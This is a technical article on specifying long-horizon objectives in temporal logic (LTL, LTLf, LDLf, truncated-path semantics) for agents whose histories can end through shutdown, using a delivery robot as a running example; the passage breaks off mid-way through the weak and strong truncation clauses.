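# Specifying long-horizon objectives for agents that may be shut down or whose episodes end

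## Objectives over all future times, and three ways a history can end

A long-horizon objective is a goal that covers an agent's whole future, while an ordinary instruction covers only its next step or current task. Typical examples are "never spill", "eventually deliver the parcel" and "collect as much reward as possible from now on". Two fields define such goals exactly. In formal verification, the part of computer science that proves programs correct, researchers write them in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". Amir Pnueli proposed using this logic for programs in 1977. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, researchers write them as a sum of rewards over time.

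Standard temporal logic is defined only for histories that never end, and reward sums for long-lived agents usually run over an infinite future. But actual agents stop when operators switch them off, batteries fail, or training runs reach their last step. An objective for such an agent needs a rule for histories that end, and two reasonable rules can give opposite results for the same run.

### Histories, policies and rewards

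The simplest model of something that changes in steps is a *transition system*. It has a set of states, some of them initial; a set of actions; and transitions, each of which leads from a state to a next state by an action. It also has *atomic propositions*, simple statements that are true or false in each state, and a labelling $L$, where $L(s)$ is the set of propositions true in state $s$. A *history* is a finite or infinite sequence of states, or of actions and observations, in time order. Other words for a history are trace, path, run, execution and behaviour, with small differences that rarely matter here.

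The running example is a delivery robot in an office building. It carries cups and parcels on a tray and radios status reports to a control desk. The objectives use the propositions *spill* (some of the load is falling onto the floor), *delivered* (the recipient has the load), *report* (the robot is sending a report) and *off* (the robot has no power). One objective also uses *parked* (the robot is standing in its bay).

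A *policy* is a rule that maps the history so far to the agent's next action. The same policy can lead to many different histories, because doors, lifts and people do not always respond to the robot in the same way. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a wet corridor, for example, the action "drive on" might lead to the far door with probability 0.98 and to a skid with probability 0.02.

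The *return* of a history is the sum of the rewards along it, usually discounted:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, $\gamma = 0.99$ keeps the sum within $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. With $\gamma = 1$ there is no such bound. A robot that earns 1 for each report and reports forever has an infinite return, and one whose rewards run +1, −1, +1, −1 without end has no return at all, since the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. An *episode* is one run of an agent from a start state to an end, and its return is always an ordinary finite sum. So reward sums are easy on finite histories and need care on endless ones. Temporal logic has the opposite trouble.

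### Linear temporal logic on an endless history

Linear temporal logic (LTL) states properties of a single infinite history. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not", "and", "or" and a few temporal operators. Take an infinite history $h = s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$ and write $h^i$ for the part of it that starts at $s_i$. Then:

- a proposition $p$ holds on $h$ if $p$ is in $L(s_0)$;
- X φ ("next φ") holds on $h$ if φ holds on $h^1$;
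- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds on $h$ if ψ holds on some $h^i$ and φ holds on every $h^k$ with $k < i$;
- F φ ("eventually φ") is short for *true* U φ, so φ holds on some $h^i$;
- G φ ("always φ") is short for not F not φ, so φ holds on every $h^i$;
- φ W ψ ("weak until") is short for (φ U ψ) or G φ.

The two untils differ in whether the second condition must eventually hold. "Not-parked U delivered" means that the robot stays out of its bay until it has delivered, and that it does deliver. "Not-parked W delivered" also holds if the robot never delivers, as long as it never parks.

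Four objectives will recur. G not-spill means that the robot never spills. F delivered means that at some moment the load is with its recipient. GF report means that at every moment a report is still to come, so an infinite history contains infinitely many reports. FG parked means that from some moment on the robot is always in its bay.

The clause for X assumes that time never runs out, because it refers to $h^1$ and so to a next state. The last state of a finite history has no next state. Declaring every X formula false there, or every one true, gives absurd results under the usual laws of the logic. G φ is equivalent to "φ and X G φ", so if X G φ is false at the last state, G φ is false there and, working backwards, at every earlier state. A robot that never spilled anything during a finite history would then violate G not-spill. F φ is equivalent to "φ or X F φ", so if X F φ is true at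 the last state, every finite history satisfies F delivered, even if no delivery occurs. LTLf, the version of LTL for finite and complete histories, therefore needs its own clauses.

The models that accompany LTL carry the same assumption. In the standard textbook *Principles of Model Checking*, Baier and Katoen (2008) assume that a transition system has no *terminal states* (states without outgoing transitions, called *dead ends* here). They consider this a simplification rather than a serious restriction, and they give two ways to ensure it. An engineer can first search the model for dead ends and repair them, since a dead end in a system of parallel processes usually means a deadlock. Their example is a pair of traffic lights that both start on red, each waiting for the other to change. The engineer can instead add a transition from each dead end to a new state $s_{stop}$ that leads only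 to itself. A footnote mentions a third option, adapting the theory to finite paths, which requires distinguishing paths that cannot continue from those that could continue but have not.

Repairing dead ends makes sense for traffic lights, but the designers of a robot with an off switch want it to be able to stop. That leaves either extending the history or changing the logic.

Most of the classic work extends a finite history into an infinite one. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) does this by repeating the final state of a terminating execution forever. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) explains that a program that has terminated is the same as one that keeps running with its state fixed. *Fairness and Hyperfairness* (Lamport, 2000) also represents halting by an infinite run of *stuttering steps*, in which no relevant variable changes. Lamport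 adds in a footnote that a formalism must allow infinite sequences and that it does not matter whether it allows finite ones.

The choice between repeating the final state and moving to a fresh $s_{stop}$ matters for the robot because it can change whether an objective is satisfied. If the power fails while the robot is sending a report and the final state repeats, *report* is true at every later moment, so the robot satisfies GF report even though it has no power. If the robot instead moves to an $s_{stop}$ where only *off* is true, it violates GF report. If the power fails while the robot is parked in the bay and it moves to $s_{stop}$, it satisfies FG parked only if whoever builds the model makes *parked* true there. G not-spill and F delivered each have the same truth value under both extensions, as long as neither *spill* nor *delivered* becomes newly true in the added state.

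### Safety, liveness and what a finite history can settle

Alpern and Schneider's theory of properties underlies that split among the four objectives. They treat a property as the set of infinite histories that satisfy it, and they single out two kinds. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens.

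$P$ is a *safety property* if every history outside $P$ has a finite beginning with no continuation in $P$. Katoen (2019), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, calls such a beginning a *bad prefix*. A bad prefix is minimal if no shorter beginning of it is also bad. For G not-spill, the minimal bad prefixes are the histories that stop at the first spill. Whether a prefix is bad can depend on more than its last state. In Katoen's example, a cash machine may pay out only after a correct PIN, so a payout violates the property only if no correct PIN came before it.

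$P$ is a *liveness property* if every finite history has some infinite continuation that puts it in $P$, so no beginning rules $P$ out. F delivered, GF report and FG parked are all liveness properties. One delivery satisfies F delivered permanently, but no finite history settles GF report or FG parked. Alpern and Schneider deliberately allowed for properties like GF report, where the good thing is an infinite collection of events and never happens at any one time.

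| Objective | Kind | Can a finite beginning show failure? | Can a finite beginning show success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G not-spill | safety | yes, at the first spill | no |
| F delivered | liveness | no | yes, on delivery |
| GF report | liveness | no | no |
| FG parked | liveness | no | no |

Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Not-parked U delivered", for example, combines the safety property "not-parked W delivered" with the liveness property F delivered. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is such a combination. Let the *closure* of $P$ be the set of histories all of whose finite beginnings also begin some history in $P$. The closure is a safety property. Let $L$ contain $P$ together with everything outside the closure. The histories in both the closure and $L$ are exactly those in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite history can continue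 into it. If the history can continue into $P$, that continuation is in $L$. If it cannot, all its continuations lie outside the closure and so are in $L$. Every objective therefore combines a safety part, which a finite record can refute if it is violated, with a liveness part, which no finite record can refute, and a shutdown affects the two parts differently.

Some people have considered the second part suspect. In *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, Schneider and Lamport (1988) dispute Edsger Dijkstra's argument against fairness requirements, which say roughly that an action that stays possible must eventually occur. They point out that the same argument would make termination a meaningless requirement, because nobody can refute "this program terminates" by watching the program for a finite time.

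The "no" entries in the table assume that any continuation is possible, but a particular robot in a particular building has fewer possible continuations. Lamport calls a system together with a liveness property *machine closed* if every finite history the system can produce has an infinite continuation that the system can also produce and that satisfies the property. If the robot can enter an *off* state before the delivery, and it never leaves that state and delivers nothing while in it, then some histories it can produce have no continuation that contains a delivery. The robot and F delivered are then no longer machine closed, and a finite history can refute F delivered. If the robot also sends no reports while off, any entry into *off* refutes GF report. Whether an eventuality remains undecided at shutdown therefore depends on which continuations the model allows.

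### Complete, truncated, or off while time continues

Suppose that the robot's log shows forty steps, no spill, no delivery, and then nothing. Three different endings fit the log.

The history may be *complete*, meaning that nothing can follow it in the model. Baier and Katoen call this a maximal path, which is either infinite or ends in a dead end. A complete finite history is natural when the model covers a single job. De Giacomo, in *From Infinite to Finite Traces and Back*, describes an agent that repeatedly acquires a goal, works out a strategy and executes it, with each phase finite, and says that finite versions of LTL have become popular in this setting. If the forty steps are complete, F delivered has failed because there was no delivery and there will be none, while G not-spill has held throughout.

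The history may instead be *truncated*, meaning that something cut it off when more could have followed. In Baier and Katoen's vending machine example, the sequence pay, select, soda, pay, select, soda starts in an initial state, but it is not a path in their sense because the machine can still move on from its last state. A truncated history leaves F delivered undecided and, strictly speaking, G not-spill as well, since the spill might have come at step 41.

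Verification usually excludes truncated histories by assuming *progress*, which rules out runs that stop where they could continue. van Glabbeek and Hofner (2019) hold that no interesting liveness property holds without this assumption. If a run could legitimately stop forever after its first step, F delivered would fail in nearly every model. They add that progress holds in almost any context, which is fair for programs on working hardware but not for an agent designed so that other people can interrupt it at any moment.

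Or the robot may be off in an *absorbing state*, which is never left, while time continues. The history is then infinite, and ordinary LTL applies to it unchanged. The tutorial *Safety versus Liveness* discusses a similar case in concurrent programming, where processes take turns using a shared resource and any of them should be free to halt when it is not using the resource. A process that halts stays at one point in its code forever. Weak fairness is the condition that a step which remains possible forever must eventually occur. It would forbid halting if applied to the whole process, so the specification must allow such halts. With the robot off and nothing changing, F delivered fails and G not-spill holds, as they do for the complete history. GF report and FG parked, as above, depend on what is true in the absorbing state. In an MDP, the modeller must also choose the reward for each step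 spent there, commonly zero.

### The agent's history and the world's

When a robot loses power and stops, events in the building around it continue. Lamport (2018), in *Stuttering Steps*, gives a reason to keep the robot's history separate from the building's, although he writes about clocks and does not discuss shutdown. The formula x + y = 1 does not imply that there is no z. Similarly, he argues, a state should assign values to all possible variables, including those that a given specification never mentions. A specification of a clock with hours and minutes must therefore allow steps in which its display stays the same, because otherwise it would imply that no clock in the universe displays seconds.

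In the robot example, the *world's history* is the sequence of full states, which include the cups, the corridors and the people. The *agent's history* includes only the robot's own states, or its actions and observations. After a permanent shutdown, the agent's history either stops or repeats, while the world's history keeps changing.

An objective can be met in the world's history but not in the robot's, or the other way round. Suppose the robot loses power on a ramp with a full cup on its tray, and the cup slides off ten minutes later. The spill is part of the world's history but not the robot's, which ended when the power failed. Or suppose a passer-by takes the parcel from the dead robot and carries it to the right desk. F delivered is then true of the world's history but false of the robot's. Stating the objective over the world's history removes the question of what to do when the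 agent's history ends, because the world's history continues. But events after the shutdown then count towards whether the robot met its objective, even though it can no longer influence them.

### Pauses, power cuts, time limits, successors and copies

When an agent stops in practice, we have to work out which ending applies, if any. The mildest case is a pause, such as when an operator suspends the robot at noon and resumes it at two. In the world's history, *off* is true for two hours and then false again, so *off* is not absorbing and nothing has ended. The robot's own log may show no gap, with the noon state directly before the two o'clock state. If the other propositions keep their values during the pause, the world's history only repeats a state that the log records once, so a formula that contains neither *off* nor the "next" operator X has the same verdict on both histories. The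 formula X *report* may have different verdicts. The record up to one o'clock is the same for a pause and a permanent shutdown, because they differ only in what happens afterwards.

Whether a shutdown completes a history or truncates it depends on the model, so anyone classifying a shutdown has to say which model they mean. Suppose a robot loses power. If the model has no transition for power failure, the robot's last state still had successors, and the history is truncated. If the modeller adds a "failed" state with no way out, the same event produces a complete history. If that state has a loop to itself, the history is infinite, with the robot off in an absorbing state.

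A time limit can also either truncate a history or complete it. If an engineer stops every training run after 1,000 steps but the robot could have continued, the histories are truncated. If the state includes a clock and the model allows no action at step 1,000, the histories are complete. Learning algorithms need to treat these cases differently, which matters when they learn objectives over all future times from finite episodes.

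When a successor replaces an agent, it matters which agent the objective refers to. Suppose the building's managers scrap robot A and assign robot B to the same round. A's history has ended, but the world's history continues and contains B's reports. GF report can still hold over the world's history if *report* means "the robot on duty is reporting", but not if it means "A is reporting".

Copying an agent makes the phrase "the agent's history" ambiguous. If the same program runs in two bodies from noon on, there are two histories with a common beginning, and switching off one body ends one of them. GF report can then be false of the body that was switched off, true of the other, and true of the building as a whole. LTL doesn't determine which history to use, because it evaluates a formula on one history that someone has to choose first.

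### When an objective is well defined

In the rest of this discussion, an objective is *well defined* if it assigns a value to every history that can occur, including those that end. Formally, it is a function on the whole of $H$, the set of all finite and infinite histories the agent can have. Its values are "true" and "false" for a temporal formula and numbers for a return.

The same objective can therefore be well defined in one setting but not in another. F delivered with the standard semantics is well defined for a robot that never stops, but adding one reachable dead end to the model makes it ill-defined, because $H$ then contains a finite history for which the standard semantics gives no verdict. We can fix this by adding a clause to the logic for histories that end, or by changing the model so that none of them does. If the power can fail at any moment, every finite beginning of every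 history belongs to $H$ as a possible truncated history, and the objective needs a verdict for each. The logics for that case have weak and strong views, which differ in how readily they count a truncated run as satisfying the objective. The undiscounted return is well defined if all histories are finite but can fail to be when they are not, as the alternating rewards showed.

An objective can be well defined and still be a poor statement of what anyone wanted. The rule that a halted robot repeats its last state makes GF report well defined, but it also lets the robot satisfy that objective by losing power in mid-report. G not-spill is well defined under any of the extensions above, and a robot that someone switches off before its first trip satisfies it. Katoen notes that doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property, which is why specifications pair safety with liveness.

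A liveness property can also be weaker than what people want. Lamport argues that it is meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies one, since answering would take an infinite observation and "real systems don't run forever". People want a program to terminate within, say, a hundred years. Proving that would require distracting assumptions about timing, so they prove that it terminates eventually, which at least rules out infinite loops. This is a reasonable compromise when analyzing a program. But if an agent's whole instruction is F delivered, it can satisfy that instruction by delivering a cup of coffee after ninety years.

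## Temporal logic when the history is finite and complete

When the robot's history is finite and nothing can follow it, LTLf gives every LTL formula a truth value on that history. Much later work takes its definition of LTLf from *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013). LTLf uses the same formulas as LTL, but some of them have quite different meanings.

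### The clauses, and two kinds of "next"

Let $h = s_0 s_1 \dots s_n$ be a complete history with at least one state, and let $i$ be a position between 0 and $n$. "Not", "and" and "or" work as usual. The other clauses are:

- a proposition $p$ holds at $i$ if $p$ is in $L(s_i)$;
- X φ holds at $i$ if $i < n$ and φ holds at $i+1$;
- φ U ψ holds at $i$ if there is a $j$ with $i \le j \le n$ such that ψ holds at $j$ and φ holds at every $k$ with $i \le k < j$.

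A formula holds on $h$ if it holds at position 0. F and G are the same abbreviations as before, so F φ means that φ holds at some moment up to and including the last one, and G φ means that φ holds at every such moment.

The condition $i < n$ in the clause for X makes it a *strong next*, which means that X φ is true only if a next moment exists. At position $n$ even X *true* is false, so the formula "not X *true*" holds only at the last moment. This formula is usually abbreviated *last*, and it is never true on an infinite history.

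The *weak next* operator, written N here, is short for "not X not". N φ means that if there is a next moment, φ holds at it. At the last moment, N φ is true for every φ, even *false*.

Having both operators removes the absurd results of treating all X formulas alike at the end of a history. G φ is equivalent to "φ and N G φ", and F φ is equivalent to "φ or X F φ". At the last moment, N G not-spill is true, so a robot that never spilled satisfies G not-spill. X F delivered is false at that moment, so a robot that never delivered violates F delivered.

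The idea is about as old as the other classic work on temporal logic for programs. Bauer and Haslum (2010), in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, credit the version with both next operators to Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli. A footnote in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) traces finite-history logics to earlier papers that Pnueli co-wrote, such as Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck (1985), and adds that the usual citation, Manna and Pnueli's 1995 book, does not mention finite traces.

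### Laws that fail and laws that are new

On an infinite history every moment has exactly one successor, so "not X p" and "X not-p" are equivalent. In LTLf they are not. The last moment has no successor, so "X p" and "X not-p" are both false there, and "not X p" is true. "X not-p" still implies "not X p", but the converse fails. Someone who wants to write "the robot will not be reporting at the next moment" therefore has to decide whether it counts as a violation if the power fails first. It does under "X not-report" but not under "not X report".

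LTLf also has laws that LTL lacks. The simplest is F *last*, which means that every history ends. Roşu (2016), in *Finite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, builds a complete proof system around a stronger principle, which he calls coinduction. If "N φ implies φ" holds on all finite histories, then φ holds on all of them. The proof is by induction on length. On a history with one state, N φ is true automatically, so φ holds. On a history with two states, φ holds at the second state by the previous step, so N φ holds at the first, and hence φ does too. The same argument extends to longer histories. Roşu shows that coinduction is equivalent to the usual induction rule of LTL together with F *last*. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) gave a different completeness proof with fewer and more conventional axioms.

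One of Roşu's examples carries over to the robot. Suppose that whenever the robot is driving, there is a next moment, and at that moment it is either still driving or has delivered:

$$\text{G}(\textit{driving} \rightarrow \text{X}(\textit{driving} \text{ or } \textit{delivered}))$$

If the robot starts out driving, every finite history that satisfies this formula contains a delivery. Without one, the robot would still be driving at the last moment, and the formula would require another moment after it. An infinite history can satisfy the formula without a delivery, because the robot can drive forever. So a requirement about single steps, which looks like a safety property, implies an eventuality once time is finite. The formula doesn't make the robot deliver, though. If the battery dies in mid-corridor, the history violates the formula, because the strong next requires another moment.

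Even people who work with these logics get such points wrong. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested two classes of students and the attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logics. Some questions asked which equations hold in LTLf, such as whether "not X a" equals "X not-a" and whether GF a equals FG a. The students got about 7% of the equation questions wrong, and the attendees about 21%. Comparing these rates means little, because the groups did not all answer the same questions, and the students had recently had a lecture on LTLf while the attendees had no refresher on the semantics. But when the attendees were asked to write formulas from English descriptions, they got about a third wrong.

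### "Always eventually" and "eventually always" become the same

GF p and FG p differ on infinite histories, but in LTLf both mean that p holds at the last moment.

On a finite history $s_0 \dots s_n$, GF p and FG p are both equivalent to F(*last* and p), because each holds exactly when p holds at $n$. If GF p holds, then F p holds at $n$. No position comes after $n$, so p holds at $n$. G p therefore also holds at $n$, and so FG p holds on the history. Conversely, if FG p holds, then G p holds at some position $i \le n$, so p holds at $n$. Since $n$ is at or after every position, F p holds at every position, which is GF p.

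Over an infinite history, GF report requires the robot to keep reporting forever. In LTLf, it requires only that the robot report in its final step, so a robot that sends a thousand reports but is silent in that step violates it. FG parked and GF parked both require only that the robot be in its bay in the final step, wherever it was before.

De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "eventually" and "always" directly inside each other has no use in LTLf. Nesting them is still useful when an "if" separates them. For example, G(request → F report) requires a report at or after every request, which for most robots is probably closer to what the designer wanted from GF report.

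Other objectives become impossible. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) gives a formula that fits a robot's patrol between two floors. The robot must visit floor A at some point, every visit to A must have a visit to B at the same moment or later, every visit to B must likewise have a visit to A, and the robot is never on both floors at once. The robot can satisfy this over an infinite history by going back and forth, but not over a finite one, because whichever floor it visits last still requires a later visit to the other. A designer who reuses this LTL formula for finite episodes therefore gives the robot a task it cannot complete.

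The lost distinction can be recovered by looking at many finite histories instead of one. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) defines properties of an infinite history by how many of its finite prefixes satisfy an LTLf formula: all, some, infinitely many, or all but finitely many. For example, the LTLf formula F(*last* and p) is true of a prefix if p holds at its end. If infinitely many prefixes satisfy it, the infinite history satisfies GF p. If all but finitely many do, it satisfies FG p. This works for a robot that runs forever and whose record people inspect from time to time, but not for a robot whose history has ended, because that history has only finitely many prefixes.

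### What LTLf can express, and what reasoning with it costs

De Giacomo and Vardi show that LTLf can express exactly the same properties as first-order logic over finite sequences, in which a formula can quantify over moments, compare their order and refer to the propositions true at each. *Star-free* regular expressions can also describe exactly these properties. Regular expressions describe patterns in a sequence using choice, concatenation and repetition. Star-free ones cannot use unrestricted repetition but may use complement.

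Unrestricted repetition is useful, though. "Report at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, whatever happens at the odd steps" is a sensible instruction, and no LTLf formula expresses it. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore propose *linear dynamic logic on finite traces* (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ holds at $i$ if there is some $j$, with $i \le j \le n$, such that the stretch of history from $i$ to $j$ matches the expression ρ and φ holds at $j$. The dual [ρ]φ means that φ holds at the end of every such stretch. X p becomes ⟨*true*⟩p, p U q becomes ⟨p\*⟩q, and the reporting schedule becomes

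$$[(\textit{true};\textit{true})^*]\,\textit{report}$$

LDLf can express every property that regular expressions or finite automata can. These are the same properties that can be expressed in monadic second-order logic, whose formulas can quantify over sets of moments as well as single moments.

LDLf's extra expressive power doesn't raise the complexity class of deciding whether some history satisfies a formula, which is PSPACE-complete for LTL, LTLf and LDLf. This means the problem can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, and it is at least as hard as any other problem that can be solved within such a limit. De Giacomo and Vardi show the hardness for LTLf by encoding a classical planning problem as a formula, so that a history satisfies the formula exactly when it is a working plan.

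The practical method uses finite automata, machines that read a history one state at a time and accept it if they finish in an accepting state. De Giacomo and colleagues construct the automaton directly, making each of its states a set of formulas that the rest of the history has to satisfy. For F delivered, the automaton keeps F delivered in the set until it reads a delivery. For G not-spill, it keeps G not-spill in the set and rejects as soon as it reads a spill. When the history ends, the automaton rejects if F delivered remains, because that obligation came from a strong next, but accepts if only G not-spill remains, because that one came from a weak next. The number of states can be exponential in the length of the formula.

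Before this, nearly everyone built such automata by first constructing *Büchi automata*, which read infinite histories and accept those that pass through an accepting state infinitely often. De Giacomo and colleagues quote planning papers that built the Büchi automaton for a formula and reinterpreted its accepting states as final ones. This is wrong in general, as the patrol formula shows. Its Büchi automaton has an accepting state that a finite history can reach, but the correct finite automaton accepts nothing. Finite automata are also much easier to make deterministic, so that each input leads to exactly one next state. This step is central to computing strategies automatically from LTLf objectives.

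### Repeating the last state

The older alternative is to repeat the final state forever. Bauer and Haslum call this the *infinite extension* semantics and say it is the most common choice in automated planning. It suits that field because classical planning assumes that only the planned actions change the world.

All the equivalences of LTL still hold under this reading, because two formulas that differ in value on a finite history also differ on its infinite extension, and so are not equivalent in LTL. "not X p" and "X not-p" are therefore equivalent again. The reading also adds new equivalences. For example, FG(p or q) becomes equivalent to "FG p or FG q", because one state repeats forever, and if FG(p or q) is true, at least one of p and q is true in that state.

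Bauer and Haslum also prove that infinite extension agrees with LTLf on every formula without a next operator. An "until" that comes true somewhere in the repeated tail would already have come true at the last real state, because the suffixes from that state onward are identical. GF p and FG p are therefore equivalent under infinite extension too. A robot that loses power in mid-report satisfies GF report under both semantics, so this verdict does not depend on repeating the last state.

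Disagreement needs a "next". Take a history with one state, in which the robot is reporting. X report is false in LTLf, because there is no next moment, and true under infinite extension, because the next moment is a copy of the first. A larger example, which Bauer and Haslum take from the planning literature, is

$$\text{G}(p \rightarrow \text{X} q) \text{ and } \text{G}(q \rightarrow \text{X} p)$$

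In LTLf this is equivalent to p and q never occurring, since any occurrence of either would require an endless series of later moments. Under infinite extension, a single state with both p and q satisfies it.

Roşu rejects repeating the final state in finite-trace logic because formulas can then no longer distinguish a history that has ended from one in which nothing changes. This is a serious loss for a robot with an off switch, because a robot waiting in its bay with the power on and a robot that is off in its bay would satisfy the same formulas unless the model has a proposition such as *off* to separate them. In LTLf, *last* marks the end even if the modeller left out such a proposition. But if an objective contains no "next" and the modeller has labelled the final state properly, LTLf and the repeated state give the same result.

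### Which formulas survive the move to infinite time

Another way to extend a finite history is to add infinitely many states in which a new proposition *end* is true and every other proposition is false. De Giacomo and colleagues consider this more natural when propositions stand for actions, since no actions occur after the end. They consider repeating the final state more suitable when propositions describe the state of the world. They call an LTLf formula *insensitive to infiniteness* if, for every finite history, its truth value in LTLf matches its truth value in ordinary LTL on the history extended with *end*.

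G not-spill is insensitive because *spill* is false throughout the added tail, so the tail cannot create a violation. F delivered is insensitive because *delivered* is also false there, so the tail cannot create a success. GF report and FG parked are both sensitive. In LTLf, they are true when *report* and *parked*, respectively, hold in the last real state, but both are always false on the extended history.

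Whether a given formula is insensitive can be tested mechanically. First translate the formula φ into a formula f(φ) that gives the LTLf verdict when evaluated on the extended history. The translation confines each operator to the part before *end*:

| In φ | In f(φ) |
|---|---|
| X ψ | X(f(ψ) and not *end*) |
| N ψ | X(f(ψ) or *end*) |
| F ψ | F(f(ψ) and not *end*) |
| G ψ | G(f(ψ) or *end*) |
| ψ U χ | f(ψ) U (f(χ) and not *end*) |

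Any tool for ordinary LTL can then check whether φ and f(φ) agree on all infinite histories in which *end* eventually becomes true and stays true, with every other proposition false from then on. φ is insensitive exactly when they agree on all of these histories.

De Giacomo and colleagues ran this test on the standard patterns of Declare, a language for describing business processes by constraints. All passed except G(a ≡ X not-b), which was meant to require that task b never come directly after task a. On a finite history, this formula also prohibits a from being the last task, because X not-b requires a next moment. No paper about Declare had mentioned that side effect. Replacing X with N fixes the formula. The high pass rate helps explain how people could confuse the finite and infinite readings for years without much visible harm.

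Whether a formula passes the test can depend on which of two seemingly equivalent propositions it uses. Suppose the proposition *level* is true exactly when the load is sitting safely on the tray, so that in every real state it is the opposite of *spill*. G level and G not-spill then have the same value on every finite history of the robot. But every proposition, including *level*, is false after the end, so G level fails on every extended history. "Eventually" formulas can have the opposite problem. A robot that stops with a cup still on its tray violates F not-loaded in LTLf but satisfies it on the extended history, because *loaded* is false in the tail. De Giacomo and colleagues fix these formulas with a guard that also requires at least one of the propositions describing the world to be true, which the empty tail cannot satisfy, but no such guard fixes G level.

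The test concerns one way of continuing a history, whereas Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2019), in *Do You Need Infinite Time?*, compare a finite history with all its infinite continuations. For a condition φ about a single moment, G φ holds on a finite history exactly when some continuation satisfies it, and F φ holds exactly when every continuation does. They prove that two formulas equivalent over infinite histories stay equivalent over finite ones if both follow the first rule or both follow the second. These results cover G not-spill and F delivered, but not the robot's other two objectives.

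### True for empty reasons

A formula can have the intended meaning on finite histories and still be true when the robot has done nothing to satisfy it. G(request → F report) is true on any history without a request, which logicians call *vacuous* satisfaction. This happens on infinite histories too, but a short history has fewer moments at which a request could occur. For example, the formula holds if nobody makes a request at the first moment and the robot then stops.

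The weak next operator, N, also lets a robot satisfy a formula by stopping. G(request → N report) means that after each request the robot reports at the next moment, if there is one. A robot that stops at the moment of a request satisfies this formula without reporting, but would violate it if N were replaced with the strong next, X.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, studies vacuity in agents that learn from rewards and whose LTLf objectives apply to episodes of fixed length. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The formula also requires that if the agent ever enters an activation square, it must later visit a reset square:

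$$\text{F}\,\textit{goal} \text{ and } \text{G}\,\text{not-}\textit{hole} \text{ and } \text{G}(\textit{act} \rightarrow \text{F}\,\textit{reset})$$

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through the activation square and then the reset square, and the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward.

To tell the two paths apart, Bacchiani replaces *reset* with *false*, which turns the last clause into G not-act, and checks whether each path still satisfies the whole formula. The path that avoids activation does, so it satisfies the reset clause vacuously, without needing a reset. The *vacuity score* of a policy is the proportion of its successful episodes that still satisfy the formula after this replacement. A high score may only mean that the environment leaves no other option, so Bacchiani also computes the lowest score that any policy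 could reach while satisfying the formula about as reliably. In FrozenLake, the first path shows that a policy can satisfy the clause non-vacuously, so the environment does not force a learner to always take the second path.

Bacchiani proves that a more obvious check, weakening the clause and retraining the agent to see whether its behaviour changes, can mislead when the agent is rewarded for satisfying the formula. If some policy satisfies the full formula with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one with certainty, so it is optimal for both. The two trained agents may then differ only because they happened to find different optimal policies.

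A high vacuity score can be a good result. For the clause "report every spill", the best robot never spills anything, which gives a score of 1. A high score shows that the clause had no effect in the successful episodes, but someone still has to judge whether that was the intended outcome.

### One history under three readings

Suppose the robot's whole history has three moments. At moment 0 it is parked, at moment 1 it is driving, and at moment 2 it is in a corridor sending a report. The history then ends, with no spill, no delivery and no return to the bay. The table adds two formulas to the four objectives, and a column for the *end* extension.

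| Formula | LTLf | Last state repeated | Followed by *end* forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| G not-spill | true | true | true |
| F delivered | false | false | false |
| GF report | true | true | false |
| FG parked | false | false | false |
| G(report → X report) | false | true | false |
| G(delivered → F report) | true | true | true |

The last row is true in every column only because the robot delivered nothing. FG parked is false in every column because the robot stopped in a corridor. If it had stopped in its bay, it would have satisfied FG parked under the first two readings. GF report depends just as much on when the robot stopped, since stopping one moment earlier, before its only report, would have violated it under all three readings.

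## Temporal logic when the history is cut short

LTLf is defined for complete histories, so it is unsuitable for truncated ones. If an operator cuts the robot's power after forty steps without a spill or a delivery, `F delivered` is false in LTLf and `G not-spill` is true. Either result could have changed at step 41.

People who test computer chips often have this problem, because every simulation ends but the chip is meant to keep running. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, developed a semantics for LTL on truncated histories with such tests in mind. They keep the formula unchanged and vary the rule for cases that the truncated history doesn't settle. A tester shouldn't have to replace U with W just to run a simulation, since the formula describes the chip and not the test.

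### Weak, neutral and strong views

A history may stop before it settles whether a formula φ holds. Under the *weak view*, φ counts as true in such cases, so it holds weakly if nothing has violated it yet. Under the *strong view*, φ counts as false, so it holds strongly only if everything it needs has already happened. The *neutral view* is LTLf, which requires as much evidence as a finite history can reasonably provide. F delivered needs a delivery, because a finite history can contain one, but G not-spill only needs the absence of a spill so far, because no finite history can prove that the robot will never spill.

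The exact definition evaluates formulas on what remains of the history, which may be nothing. As before, $h^i$ is the part of $h$ that starts at position $i$, and it is now the empty history if $i$ lies past the end. The clauses are:

- a proposition $p$ holds weakly on $h$ if $h$ is empty or $p$ is in $L(s_0)$, and strongly if $h$ is not empty and $p$ is in $L(s_0)$;
- "not φ" holds weakly if φ does not hold strongly, and strongly if φ does not hold weakly;
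- "φ and ψ" holds weakly if both parts do, and strongly if both parts do;
- X φ holds weakly on $h$ if φ holds weakly on $h^1$, and strongly if φ holds strongly on $h^1$;
- φ U ψ holds weakly on $h$ if there is a $k$ such that ψ holds weakly on $h^k$ and φ holds weakly on every $h^j$ with $j < k$. For the strong view, replace "weakly" with "strongly" throughout.

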